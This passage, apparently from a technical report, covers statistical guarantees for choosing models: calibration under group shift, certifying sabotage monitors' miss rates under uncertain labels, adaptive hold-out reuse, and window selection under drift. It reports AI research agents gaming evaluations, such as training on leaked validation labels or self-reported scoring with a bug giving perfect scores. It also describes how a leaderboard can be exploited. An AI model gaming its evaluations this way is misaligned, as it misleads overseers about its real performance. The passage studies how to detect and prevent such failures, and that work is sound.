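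The next simulation had six groups of cases that differed in difficulty and in how common the bad cases were. When calibration and test data both came from all six groups, the two tightest certified methods broke their limits in at most 1% of trials. When the calibration data came from three groups and the test data from the other three, the same methods broke their limits in 9% to 30% of trials, compared with a nominal failure rate of 10%. The mathematics was the same in both cases, so the change in groups caused the increase.

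In a test on AI-generated images, researchers calibrated a detector on images from four generators and tested it on images from three others, with a 20% limit. The detector never exceeded the limit when the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators, but always did when the set included all three.

Setting a threshold for each calibration group and using the most cautious one reduced these failures, but in the simulation with a 10% limit, it also reduced the share of cases the detector could clear from 62% to 2%. The method still has no formal guarantee for unseen groups.

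*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) audits models that choose from a list of options and report their confidence. Software can let such a model act alone when its confidence is above a threshold and send other cases to a person. Choosing the threshold by measured accuracy failed to keep the promised accuracy reliably in 147 of 190 evaluations with exchangeable data, while Learn then Test succeeded in all 190.

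The guarantee was less reliable on other data. A threshold calibrated in English for 95% accuracy reached that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other locales (combinations of language and region). A guarantee calibrated on clean text could also fail when the text contained ordinary typing errors. On newly collected items, the guarantee held in four of six cases for the methods with statistical bounds, including Learn then Test.

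Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, warns against confusing the target, the certified bound and the error rate observed in a test. In an image-classification experiment with 1,000 calibration images and a 5% target, one score had an observed error rate of 2.05% among accepted images, but the method certified only that the rate was at most 5%, after correcting for 315 possible rules. With this correction, a rule must accept at least 171 images to be certified, even if it makes no errors on them, which explains why some scores could not certify the target with 250 images.

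### When the labels are uncertain

A certified miss rate depends on which transcripts are labeled bad. Suppose reviewers agree that 300 transcripts are sabotage but disagree about another 60. A monitor catches all 300 clear cases and 30 of the disputed ones. Its measured miss rate is zero on the clear cases but 8.3% if the disputed ones count as sabotage. If certification requires 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%, the monitor passes only when the disputed cases are excluded.

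The team should therefore write its labelling rule before it sees the monitors' results. It can also treat the two definitions as separate risks in Learn then Test and require a candidate to pass both. Labels based on consequences, such as whether the agent deleted a protected file, are easier to apply than labels based on intent, because the same edit could be an accident or sabotage.

Some labels also depend on a somewhat arbitrary cut-off. Nghiem and colleagues called a checkpoint dangerous if GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rated more than 6% of its scored answers as misaligned. Checkpoints just above and just below 6% differ very little, and a different judge or sample of answers could swap their labels. Labelling runs by their training data would have been worse, because one of the three test datasets was designed to cause misalignment but the models trained on it did not become dangerous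 by this measure.

Small labelling errors matter more when bad cases are rare. Suppose reviewers correctly identify all 100 bad transcripts in a log of 100,000, but mislabel 0.1% of the harmless ones as bad. About half of the transcripts labelled bad are then harmless. A perfect monitor would raise no alarm on those, so its measured miss rate would be about 50%.

Errors in the other direction make monitors look better than they are. If reviewers read only the transcripts that at least one monitor flagged, they will never label a bad case that every monitor missed, so the measured miss rate will leave out the most worrying failures. A random sample of unflagged transcripts avoids this problem, but will contain few bad cases unless it is very large.

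Teams often make up for a shortage of real bad cases with synthetic ones, for example by instructing a model to sabotage a task. A thousand such cases can give a precise miss rate, but only for sabotage produced in that way. Suppose 80% of real bad cases resemble the synthetic ones, and the monitor misses 1% of them. The other 20% are of a kind the team did not think of, and the monitor misses 40% of those. The overall miss rate is then 8.8%, but testing on more synthetic cases of the same kind would still show a rate of about 1%.

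The team can certify an overall miss rate of 1% without assuming anything about the unfamiliar cases only if it knows that those cases make up less than 1% of real bad cases. It rarely has evidence for that, so even a small set of real bad cases is a valuable separate check. If a monitor catches all of 30 independent real cases, the team can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate on such cases is at most 9.5%. This limit is much looser than a 1% limit certified on synthetic data, but it applies to the kind of behaviour the monitor will face.

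## What happens when the same evaluation data are reused?

The bounds so far do not cover *adaptive reuse*, in which a team uses earlier scores to design new candidates and then tests them on the same hold-out set. This is common, and it can make a hold-out score wrong by much more than the basic bound allows. Some methods provably limit the error. In practice, the error has usually been smaller than the theory permits, including in 2026 experiments where AI agents did the research.

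### Where the proof breaks

If the team designs checkpoint 2 after seeing checkpoint 1's score, a different hold-out set might have led to a different checkpoint 2, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to its score. The union bound doesn't fix this, because it covers a list of candidates fixed in advance, and this list depends on the hold-out data.

An extreme example shows how large the error can get. Take 10,000 yes-or-no items whose correct answers come from coin tosses, so no rule can be right more than 50% of the time on new items. An analyst who never reads the items does the following:

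1. Submit 400 sets of random answers and record the accuracy of each.
2. Flip every answer in any set that scored below 50%.
3. For each item, take the majority vote of the 400 sets.

The accuracies vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Flipping each set that scores below 50% moves it above 50%, so the 400 sets then average 50.4%. On a typical item, about 201.6 of the 400 votes are correct, with a standard deviation of 10, so the majority vote scores about 56% on the hold-out set. Its accuracy on new items is still 50%. For 401 candidates fixed in advance, the 95% margin of error would be only 2.2 points.

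*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) gives code for this procedure. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed that the error for k submissions and n items is at least of order √(k/n), whereas the margin for a fixed list grows only as √((log k)/n). With 1,600 random submissions, the vote would score about 62%, while the margin for a fixed list would be 2.4 points.

Reusing hold-out data can inflate scores even when nobody is cheating. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 hold-out examples and 10,000 attributes, all of them pure noise. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each, then combined the 500 strongest into a simple classifier. It scored over 63% on the hold-out set, although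 no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The score was inflated because the analyst had already used the same hold-out data to check each attribute, a step that looks like good practice.

### Counting the possible histories

One way to account for reuse is to extend the union bound. Suppose the team's next step depends on the hold-out set only through the feedback it has received. Each possible history of feedback then leads to one particular candidate. In principle, someone could list all of these candidates before drawing the hold-out set, so the union bound applies to that longer list. Dwork and colleagues point out that feedback that fits into k bits has at most 2ᵏ possible histories. The resulting guarantee is called a *description-length* bound.

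The majority vote depends only on whether each of the 400 random sets scored below 50%, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible votes. With 10,000 items, the margin for that many possibilities is 11.9 points, and the actual error of about 6 points is within it.

For the coding team's 20 checkpoints and 1,000 tasks, the margin depends heavily on what the team learns after each test.

| Feedback after each test | 95% margin for every score (points) |
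|---|---|
| None until all 20 checkpoints are trained | 5.8 |
| Whether the checkpoint beat the best so far | 9.2 |
| The exact number of failed tasks | 26.0 |

The bound on excess risk is still twice the margin. The oracle is now the best of the 20 checkpoints the team trained, and different feedback could have led the team to train a different 20.

Detailed logs weaken the guarantee more than scores do. A list of which of the 1,000 tasks failed has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, so after seeing one such list, the team has a margin of 59 points for its next checkpoint. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a leak of this kind, in which failure reports showed the expected answers to an agent that was trying to improve its score. In a second study, the experimenters removed those answers, fixed a split of 151 recordings for development and 107 for testing, and scored the final solutions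 themselves.

The same counting can limit the error across a sequence of approvals. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) considers an agent that proposes changes to itself and learns only whether each change was approved. It divides the allowed error among all possible histories of decisions. With ten proposals, there are 512 possible histories before the tenth and 1,023 possible tests in total, so splitting a total error level of 5% evenly gives each test a level of about 0.005%. In the paired test described earlier, an update with 15 repairs and 5 breaks passed at the 5% level. At this stricter level, an update with 20 changes needs at least 19 repairs, so useful but modest improvements would often fail.

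### The Ladder

Competition organisers want to publish scores without revealing too much about the hold-out set. Blum and Hardt designed the *Ladder* for this purpose. The organiser picks a step size, such as 5 percentage points, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Compare its hold-out error with the best published error.
2. If it is lower by more than the step size, publish the new error, rounded to the nearest step.
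3. Otherwise, publish the old best error again.

An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so a step of 5 percentage points allows only about 20 improvements, however many submissions there are. The timing of these improvements and the published errors fully describe the history, so the number of possible histories grows as a power of the number of submissions rather than exponentially.

A smaller step makes the published error more precise but allows more histories. With the best compromise, the published error differs from the true error of the best submission so far by at most order

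**(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)**

With 10,000 items and 400 submissions, this is 11.5 points if the constant is one. A million submissions would raise it only to 13.2 points. The random-guess procedure also gains much less from the Ladder, because the organiser stops releasing new information once further guesses fail to beat the best one.

The guarantee covers only the best score so far, which is enough for a leaderboard. A guarantee for every submission's score would run into a known obstacle, since under a standard cryptographic assumption no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen candidates.

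Hardt's later version, the *Shaky Ladder*, adds random noise to the comparisons and to the published errors. Its error is of order n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithms, compared with n^(−1/3) for the original. For 10,000 items, these errors would be about 2.5 and 4.6 percentage points if the constants were one. Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can do substantially better than n^(−1/3) if the scores it publishes stay close to the measured ones. The proof suggests an attack by someone who already knows the answers to some easy items. The attacker can answer a few more of these correctly in each submission, so that each new random guess looks like an improvement and the leaderboard keeps giving feedback.

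Opening several accounts also weakens the Ladder when it tracks each account separately. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten accounts, the Ladder would need about ten times as many items as with one.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' *Thresholdout* answers questions about any candidate, not just the best one. It compares each candidate's average loss on the training set with its average loss on the hold-out set:

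1. If the two are within a threshold of each other, such as 4 points, return the training average.
2. If they are further apart, return the hold-out average plus random noise, and deduct one from a budget.
3. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The method also adds a little noise to the threshold. If a checkpoint fails 9% of training tasks and 10% of hold-out tasks, the team gets the answer 9% and learns little except that the two rates are close. If it instead fails 2% of training tasks and 10% of hold-out tasks, the team gets a noisy version of 10% and has one fewer correction left.

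The noise makes the procedure *differentially private*, a term from research on protecting personal data. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing any single item in the data changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. Since the answers barely depend on any one hold-out item, the team can't use them to fit its next candidate to the peculiarities of those items.

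This protection survives adaptive reuse for two reasons. Anything the team computes from private answers is still private, so the team can design the next candidate however it likes. The privacy losses from successive answers also add up predictably, which is why there is a budget. If the whole procedure is τ-differentially private, the probability that a resulting candidate's hold-out average is off by τ or more is at most 6·exp(−τ²n). With 10,000 items and a τ of 0.03, that is less than 0.1%.

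The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hold-out set, provided that few of them use any of the correction budget. However, the constants in the theorem are very large. It requires about 16 million hold-out items to answer 400 questions within 10 points of the truth with 95% probability and a budget of 10 corrections. A team could get the same accuracy by collecting a fresh set of 484 items for each question, or about 194,000 in total. The theorem requires less data than fresh sets only above roughly 30,000 questions.

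In their simulation with noise attributes, Dwork and colleagues added much less noise than the proof requires, and Thresholdout still prevented overfitting with 10,000 hold-out examples. A team that copied those settings would be relying on the simulation, not the theorem.

Thresholdout is also less suited to candidates that do far better on their own training data than on new data, as fine-tuned models often do, because nearly every question would use up a correction. Dwork and colleagues note that another estimate can replace the training average, so a team could use a separate development set.

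### Why old benchmarks held up

By 2019, researchers had tested image classifiers on the same public benchmarks for years without any of these protections. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two of the most popular benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures. Accuracy was clearly lower on the new sets, but models that did better on the old sets generally did better on the new ones too. Something other than adaptive reuse therefore seemed to have caused the drop.

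The same year, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle shows contestants a public ranking during the contest and computes the final ranking on separate data. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One explanation is that the models were similar. Mania and colleagues argued in 2019 that models in ordinary research tend to make the same predictions on most items, and proved tighter bounds for that case. The majority-vote example depends on its 400 guesses being unrelated. If 400 models err on nearly the same items, chance raises or lowers their scores together, and there is much less noise to combine.

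Blum and Hardt suggested another explanation, that researchers may effectively be running the Ladder by hand. If they use the hold-out set only to check whether a new model is well ahead of the previous best, they learn very little about individual items.

### Research agents on eight datasets

An AI agent can test many more ideas than a person, so it might overfit where people did not. Researchers can also start a fresh copy of the agent that remembers nothing, which allows an experiment that would be hard with people. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used fresh copies in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* to measure how much information about the validation data a successful strategy contains.

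They had agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight datasets, covering census records, synthetic gene data, text sentiment, two image classification tasks, image generation, language modelling and reward modelling. For up to several hundred rounds, an *explorer* agent changed its training code and saw the resulting model's validation score. They measured the models' true performance on a third set of data that no agent saw.

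Whenever the explorer reached a new best score, a second agent described the explorer's strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). A *reproducer* agent then trained a model from that description and the training data, without access to the explorer's code or the validation data.

With 32 tokens, the reproducer matched the explorer at 38 of 41 improvement points. The three failures were on the image classification tasks, and 64 tokens gave the same totals. When Bertran and colleagues left the description blank on six datasets, the reproducer did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the descriptions carried useful information. In one language-modelling run, 16 tokens were enough to preserve performance, but 8 were not.

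The test for a match was lenient, allowing a reproduced model to fall short of the original by up to 5% in relative terms. A model with 89.6% accuracy would therefore match an original with 94%. In the fine-tuning runs discussed earlier, the best and worst checkpoints typically differed by less than that. The result makes large-scale overfitting unlikely, but the test could miss overfitting of a point or two. The third dataset provides more direct evidence, since scores on it stayed close to the validation scores on all eight tasks.

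The description-length bound for the prompts is also too loose to settle the matter. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, the margin for 32-token prompts is about 20 percentage points. The bound applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

### One bit of feedback

In a second experiment, which gave a much stronger guarantee, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far, instead of seeing its score. On all eight datasets, it did as well on unseen data as the explorer with full scores, or slightly better. The agents apparently got most of the useful information from the direction of each change and didn't need its exact size.

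Bertran and colleagues fixed a limit of 50 queries and 7 improvements in advance. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to compare it with. Knowing which 6 of the other 49 queries were improvements is therefore enough to specify the history up to the seventh improvement, and there are about 14 million ways to choose those 6.

The proof applies the union bound to the 14 million models that could result, with the 5% error level split evenly across the seven improvement points. With 5,000 validation items, the margin is

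**√(ln(2 × 14,000,000 × 7 / 0.05) / (2 × 5,000)) ≈ 4.7 points**

The margin is 2.4 points for the first model, which depends on no feedback. It would be 2.8 points for fifty models fixed in advance, so adaptive search raises it by about 2 points. With exact scores, the same argument would give a margin of about 20 points.

For classification tasks, a version of the bound based on binomial probabilities is tighter when accuracy is high. On CIFAR-10, where the final model scored about 94%, the interval ran from 2.5 points below the score to 2.0 points above it. Across the five classification tasks, validation accuracy differed from accuracy on the third dataset by at most 1.9 points, and the differences lay within the intervals. In some runs, the intervals for early and late models did not overlap, so the agents had certifiably made progress.

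The team must set both limits before the search starts and make sure the agent has no other source of information about the validation data. A language model might have memorised part of a public benchmark during its training, and limiting feedback would not remove that knowledge. Bertran and colleagues argue that memorisation is unlikely to explain their results, but acknowledge that data collected after the model's training would be a better test.

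### Provoking overfitting

Bertran and colleagues tried to cause overfitting to check that their method could detect it. They told the explorer to maximise validation performance at all costs and let it read the validation examples and labels. For some datasets, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 improvement points, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the result on unseen data. The agents had mostly trained on the validation examples.

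These gains were lost in compression, as reproducers with 128-token descriptions failed to match the explorer at each of these 38 points. They also failed at 6 of the other 64, so a team could use failed reproduction as a warning sign but would get some false alarms. The test involved blatant exploitation by agents that could read the answers, so it doesn't show whether the method would catch the smaller errors that come from repeatedly looking at scores.

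### The gap on MLE-bench

Results on MLE-bench, a benchmark in which agents enter past Kaggle competitions, look less reassuring. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Toledo and colleagues in which agents had often found a better solution than the one they submitted. Choosing each agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

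Part of that gap comes from luck on the test data, which helped the submission with the best test score, so no selector could achieve the full gain on new data. The gap also doesn't show that reuse was the cause, since noisy validation scores would lead to poor choices even if the agent used them only once.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing how their agent, AIRA2, evaluated its solutions. In the earlier setup, agents wrote their own evaluation code, reported their own scores, and could split the data differently each time. One bug gave perfect validation scores regardless of the data. In the new setup, the researchers fixed the splits once, with 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final submission. They hid the labels in the last two parts and used separate software to do the scoring.

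They compared the two setups on 30 competitions with three runs each, measuring the agent's percentile rank among the human entrants. The new setup improved the average rank by 13.0 percentage points after 24 hours and 18.4 points after 72 hours. Performance kept improving under the new setup but peaked early and then declined under the old one. The chosen submissions still ranked about 4 points below those with the best test scores.

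Choosing the final submission on untouched data made only a marginal difference, though it should have helped a lot if the agent had been overfitting to the data that guided its search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that the earlier decline came from inconsistent and noisy evaluation, not memorisation, but warned that longer searches might still overfit. The new setup changed several things at once, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from fixed splits, hidden labels or external scoring, all of which a team can adopt with little effort.

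### Testing many variants and publishing the best

Reuse is harder to correct for when outsiders can't see how many candidates were tested. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

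To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points in either direction, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. A company could still have published the higher score and withdrawn the lower one. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

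If those uncertainties are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing many versions, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and 50 points for 20 versions in another. Either figure would include real differences between the versions. Picking a version that users truly prefer is legitimate, so only the part of the gain due to luck is misleading.

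Testing private versions also gives a company more user prompts to train on. In a fine-tuning experiment, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, but had limited benefits on other tasks. The model had become better at what Arena users ask for, so fresh votes from the same users would confirm that gain but not show whether the model had improved more generally.

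Many of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They recommended that Chatbot Arena publish the score of every version, including private ones, and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, such as three. If every score were public, readers could count the candidates and apply the standard correction for choosing the best of them. That correction would still be too small if a company had used earlier scores to design its later versions.

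## Can past data identify the best candidate when conditions drift?

A team that never reuses its hold-out tasks can still choose badly if those tasks come from a log that covers many months. Neighbouring records often repeat one another, so the log contains less evidence than the same number of independent records would. Old records may also describe conditions that no longer hold. A longer log provides more evidence but can also include more outdated records.

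### Records that repeat one another

Suppose the coding team has 10,000 labelled tasks in time order. Users often send several similar requests in a row, so the tasks are not independent and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. But tasks far apart in the log may be almost unrelated, and a method called *blocking* uses this.

The team cuts the log into 200 consecutive blocks of 50 tasks and averages the losses within each block. Adjacent blocks have no gap between them, so their averages may be dependent, and the usual approach is to analyze alternate blocks. The 100 odd-numbered blocks are separated by gaps of 50 tasks. If the dependence fades over that distance, their averages behave almost like independent draws. The same reasoning applies to the 100 even-numbered blocks, and the average over the whole log is the average of the odd-block and even-block results.

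A *mixing coefficient*, β, measures the remaining dependence. It is how much, on average, knowing everything up to one task changes the probabilities of events more than 50 tasks later. Treating 100 blocks as independent adds at most 99β to the probability that the guarantee fails. If β is 0.0001, the two halves together add at most about 0.02.

For 20 checkpoints and δ = 0.05, this argument gives a margin of 19 points on each hold-out error. With 10,000 independent tasks, the margin would be 1.8 points. Like the earlier calculation for software projects, blocking is conservative because it counts each block as a single item.

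The *effective sample size* is often a more realistic measure. It is the number of independent items whose average would have the same variance. If the correlation between two losses is multiplied by 0.9 for each step between them, 10,000 tasks are equivalent to about 10,000 × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9), or 526, independent ones. This figure is only as accurate as the team's estimate of the correlation, which usually comes from the same log.

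Sampling error also depends on how quickly the dependence between records fades. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (Halkiewicz, 2026) studies prediction intervals based on recent forecast errors. If dependence fades fast enough, the sampling error still shrinks as 1/√m for m records, but with a larger constant. If the dependence between records k steps apart fades as 1/√k, the error shrinks only as m^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many records instead of four.

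### Records that describe the past

Dependence between records eventually stops being a problem as the team collects more of them, as long as the log is stationary. If conditions drift, the team also has to decide how far back to look. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, developed a method for choosing this from the data.

In their setting, a batch of fresh labelled items arrives in each period, and all items are independent. Suppose the period is a month and the team wants to know a checkpoint's failure rate this month. It can average the results from the k most recent months, including this one. With high probability, the error of that average is at most φ(k) + ψ(k):

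- φ(k) is the *bias*, the largest difference between this month's true failure rate and the true rate in any month of the window.
- ψ(k) is the *noise*, a limit from Bernstein's inequality on how far the average lands from its expected value.

A longer window can only increase the bias, but it usually reduces the noise. The team can't compute either exactly, because the bias depends on the true failure rates and the noise on the true variance. Han and colleagues therefore estimate both, using an empirical Bernstein inequality for the noise, as described earlier.

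For the bias, they compare each window with every shorter one. If two averages differ by more than their combined noise, the rest of the difference must come from drift:

**estimated bias of window k = largest value, over i ≤ k, of |average over k − average over i| − noise(k) − noise(i)**

The estimate is zero if this is negative. The method picks the window with the lowest sum of estimated bias and estimated noise.

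Suppose the team labels 1,000 tasks a month. The checkpoint failed 20% of them each month for six months, then 10% each month for the most recent six. The table gives the results of the method's formulas with δ = 0.05, assuming the measured rates equal the true ones.

| Window (months) | Average failure rate | Estimated noise (points) | Estimated bias (points) | Sum (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
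| 1 | 10.0% | 5.6 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 10.0% | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 10.0% | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 13.3% | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 15.0% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Of the twelve possible windows, nine months has the lowest sum, so the method's estimate of the failure rate is 13.3%, when the true rate is 10%. The three outdated months moved the average by 3.3 points, which is less than the 3.4 points of combined noise in the six-month and nine-month windows, so the method could not detect the change. It did detect the change in the twelve-month window.

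### Why the chosen window is nearly the best one

Han and colleagues proved that an error like this one is limited. With probability at least 1 − δ,

**error of the estimate ≤ 3 × the lowest value, over all windows k, of (bias(k) + estimated noise(k))**

The bias here is the true bias. This is an oracle inequality whose oracle is the best window, not the best candidate. In the example, the six-month window has no bias and 1.8 points of noise, so the bound is 5.4 points. The actual error is 3.3 points, which is within the bound.

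With the stated probability, every window's average differs from the right answer by at most that window's true bias plus its estimated noise. When this holds, the estimated bias of any window is at most twice its true bias. The next step of the proof is to compare the chosen window with any other window k.

If the chosen window is longer than k, the definition of estimated bias implies that the two averages differ by at most the chosen window's sum from the table plus the noise of k. The chosen window has the lowest sum, so its sum is at most that of k, which is at most the noise of k plus twice its bias. The two averages therefore differ by at most twice the bias of k plus twice its noise. The error of k itself adds at most its bias plus its noise, so the chosen window's error is at most three times the bias of k plus three times its noise.

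If the chosen window is shorter than k, it lies inside k, so its bias is no greater than that of k. Its error is therefore at most the bias of k plus the sum for k, which is within the same limit. Restating the bound with the true noise instead of the estimated noise adds a logarithmic factor.

### How much history slow drift allows

Suppose each period has one item and the true risk changes by at most 0.001 from one period to the next. Up to constants and logarithms, a window of k periods has a bias of at most 0.001 × (k − 1) and noise of about 1/√k.

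| Window (periods) | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

If the drift per period is at most Δ, the best window is of order Δ^(−2/3) periods and the error is of order Δ^(1/3). Ignoring constant factors, a drift of 0.001 per period gives a window of about 100 periods and an error of about 0.1. Halving the error requires drift eight times slower. Earlier work had shown that this order of error is the best possible, and the method of Han and colleagues achieves it without knowing Δ.

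Labeling more items in each period helps much more than adding older periods. With 1,000 items per period and the same drift, the same calculation gives a window of about 10 periods and an error of about 0.01.

### Comparing candidates when both are changing

To choose between two checkpoints, the team only needs to estimate the difference between their failure rates. If checkpoint A's true failure rate is 3 percentage points lower than B's, but the team picks B because it estimates that B fails less often, the estimated difference must be off by at least 3 points. The excess risk is therefore never larger than the error in the estimated difference.

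Han and colleagues apply their window method to the difference in loss on each item, as in the paired comparison described earlier. This cancels much of the noise and can also cancel drift. Suppose candidate A fails 10% of tasks in spring and candidate B fails 12%, then harder tasks in autumn raise the rates to 20% and 22%. The spring data would underestimate both autumn failure rates by 10 points, but the difference is still 2 points, so the spring data remain useful for choosing between A and B.

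With more than two candidates, the method runs a knockout tournament. It pairs them up, keeps the apparent winner of each pair, and repeats until one remains. Twenty candidates need 19 comparisons over five rounds. The best candidate may lose to a slightly worse one, which may then lose to one slightly worse still. If every possible comparison is accurate to within 1 point, the final winner can be up to 5 points worse than the best candidate.

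For squared loss, Han and colleagues proved a sharper bound for the tournament. If conditions have been stable over the last n items, the winner's avoidable risk is at most a constant times the oracle's, plus a remainder of order 1/n, ignoring logarithms. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of inputs stays fixed and only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, so it would not cover a shift from web development tasks to data analysis.

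In an early test on 16 years of apartment sales in Dubai, the method had a mean squared error of 0.071. The best fixed window, four months, had an error of 0.069, and the longest had 0.095. The researchers' noise estimate omitted the term for the range of the losses, so the theorem did not strictly cover the version they tested.

### A better tournament, tested on share returns

*The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removed the assumption that the inputs keep the same distribution, and also improved the tournament. In each round, the new version picks one remaining candidate at random as the *pivot* and compares it with all the others. Those that beat the pivot go on to the next round. If none do, the pivot wins the tournament.

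The small losses no longer add up over many rounds. If a pivot eliminates the oracle, the eventual winner must have beaten that pivot to stay in the tournament. At most two comparisons therefore separate the winner from the oracle, however many candidates there are. The expected number of comparisons still grows only linearly with the number of candidates.

Their theorem covers squared loss with bounded outcomes and forecasts. It bounds the avoidable risk of the winner by a constant times that of the oracle, plus a remainder proportional to

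**log(Mt/δ) × the lowest value, over all windows, of (largest distribution shift in the window + 1/number of validation items in it)**

for M candidates and t periods. The distribution shift is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The theorem assumes independent data, which financial returns are not. Capponi and colleagues suggest treating the result as conditional on the underlying state of the market in each period.

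The method was tested on the daily returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. Each month, it chose among linear models and random forests trained on different amounts of past data. The table shows how much each selection method reduced squared error, averaged over the industries, compared with always forecasting a return of zero.

| Validation data used to choose | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 recession |
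|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive window | 4.9% | 2.7% | 12.5% | 4.1% |
| Last 32 months | 2.2% | 0.9% | 9.6% | −0.1% |
| Last 128 months | 4.1% | −3.1% | 12.3% | 3.5% |
| All history | 4.3% | −3.1% | 11.7% | 3.9% |

The adaptive window came first in every column, although some of its leads were tiny and the first two recession columns cover only five and six months. Among the fixed windows, the short one did best in the 1990 recession, the medium one in 2001 and the longest in 2007–2009.

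Capponi and colleagues suggest that a long window could do well in a crisis because recent crisis data are very noisy and an earlier crisis may resemble the current one more than the calm months just before it do. But a rolling window can reach the earlier crisis only by including everything in between. A coding team whose users send similar tasks every January would have the same problem.

The list also needs to include models that suit the conditions. In all three recessions, a linear model trained on the last 64 months beat a random forest trained on all history in more than half of the industries. A flexible model needs more data, so it has to learn from older conditions. If the list had contained only models trained on the full history, no selection method could have chosen the 64-month linear model.

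### Dependence and drift together

Real logs usually have both drift and dependence, and the theory for handling them together is less complete. Halkiewicz gives a bound for prediction intervals with one term for drift and another for noise, and the noise term is enlarged to allow for dependence. If conditions change smoothly over a series of T observations, the best window is of order T^(2/3) and the error in the interval's coverage is of order T^(−1/3). For 1,000 observations, ignoring constants, the window is about 100 and the error is about 0.1. Dependence that fades quickly changes the constants but not these rates.

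On 99 real series, intervals based on recent errors were better than those based on the full error history in 86% of comparisons. This result concerns the width and coverage of intervals around one model's forecasts, not a choice between models.

*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) uses resampling to adapt to dependence. The method fits a forecast to a long window and checks whether it does much worse on recent data than a forecast fitted only to that recent data. It then uses the longest window that passes this check against every shorter one.

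To decide what counts as "much worse", the method draws many random samples from the shorter window, refits the forecast to each, and measures how much the loss rises by chance. When the data are dependent, it draws blocks of consecutive records to preserve the dependence within each block. The block length grows as the cube root of the window length, so a window of 1,000 records has blocks of about 10. The justification holds only in the limit of large windows, and the version for dependent data also assumes that the data are stationary.

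### When the distribution moves but the best model does not

A bound based on the total shift in the distribution can be too pessimistic, because many changes don't affect which model is best. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, measure only the harmful part, which they call *oracle drift*. It is how much worse a model fitted to unlimited past data does today than one fitted to unlimited data from today. The "oracle" is the best model in a whole family, such as all linear models, not the best on a short list.

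In one of their examples, the outcomes become noisier over time but their relation to the inputs stays the same. Every model's squared loss rises by the same amount, so the best model does not change and the oracle drift is zero. A team that looked only at the change in loss would throw away old data that are still useful.

Oracle drift is also zero when the mix of inputs changes but a linear model remains exactly right for all of them. This result requires the family to contain the true relation, so it doesn't carry over to a short list of imperfect checkpoints. Suppose checkpoint A fails 5% of web tasks and 20% of data tasks, while B fails 10% of both. If 80% of tasks are web tasks, A is better, failing 8% overall. If only 40% are, A fails 14% and B is better, although neither checkpoint's failure rate on either kind of task has changed.

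When the best model does move, a small movement adds very little risk, because squared loss is nearly flat around its minimum. Brock and Nagler show that oracle drift grows with the square of the movement, while older bounds, based on the overall change in risk, grow in proportion to it. Suppose a model has one parameter whose best value drifts by about 0.001 per period. Ignoring constants, the best choice under their analysis is to use about 100 periods of data, with an excess risk of about 0.01. Under the older bounds, it is to use about 32 periods, with an excess risk of about 0.03.

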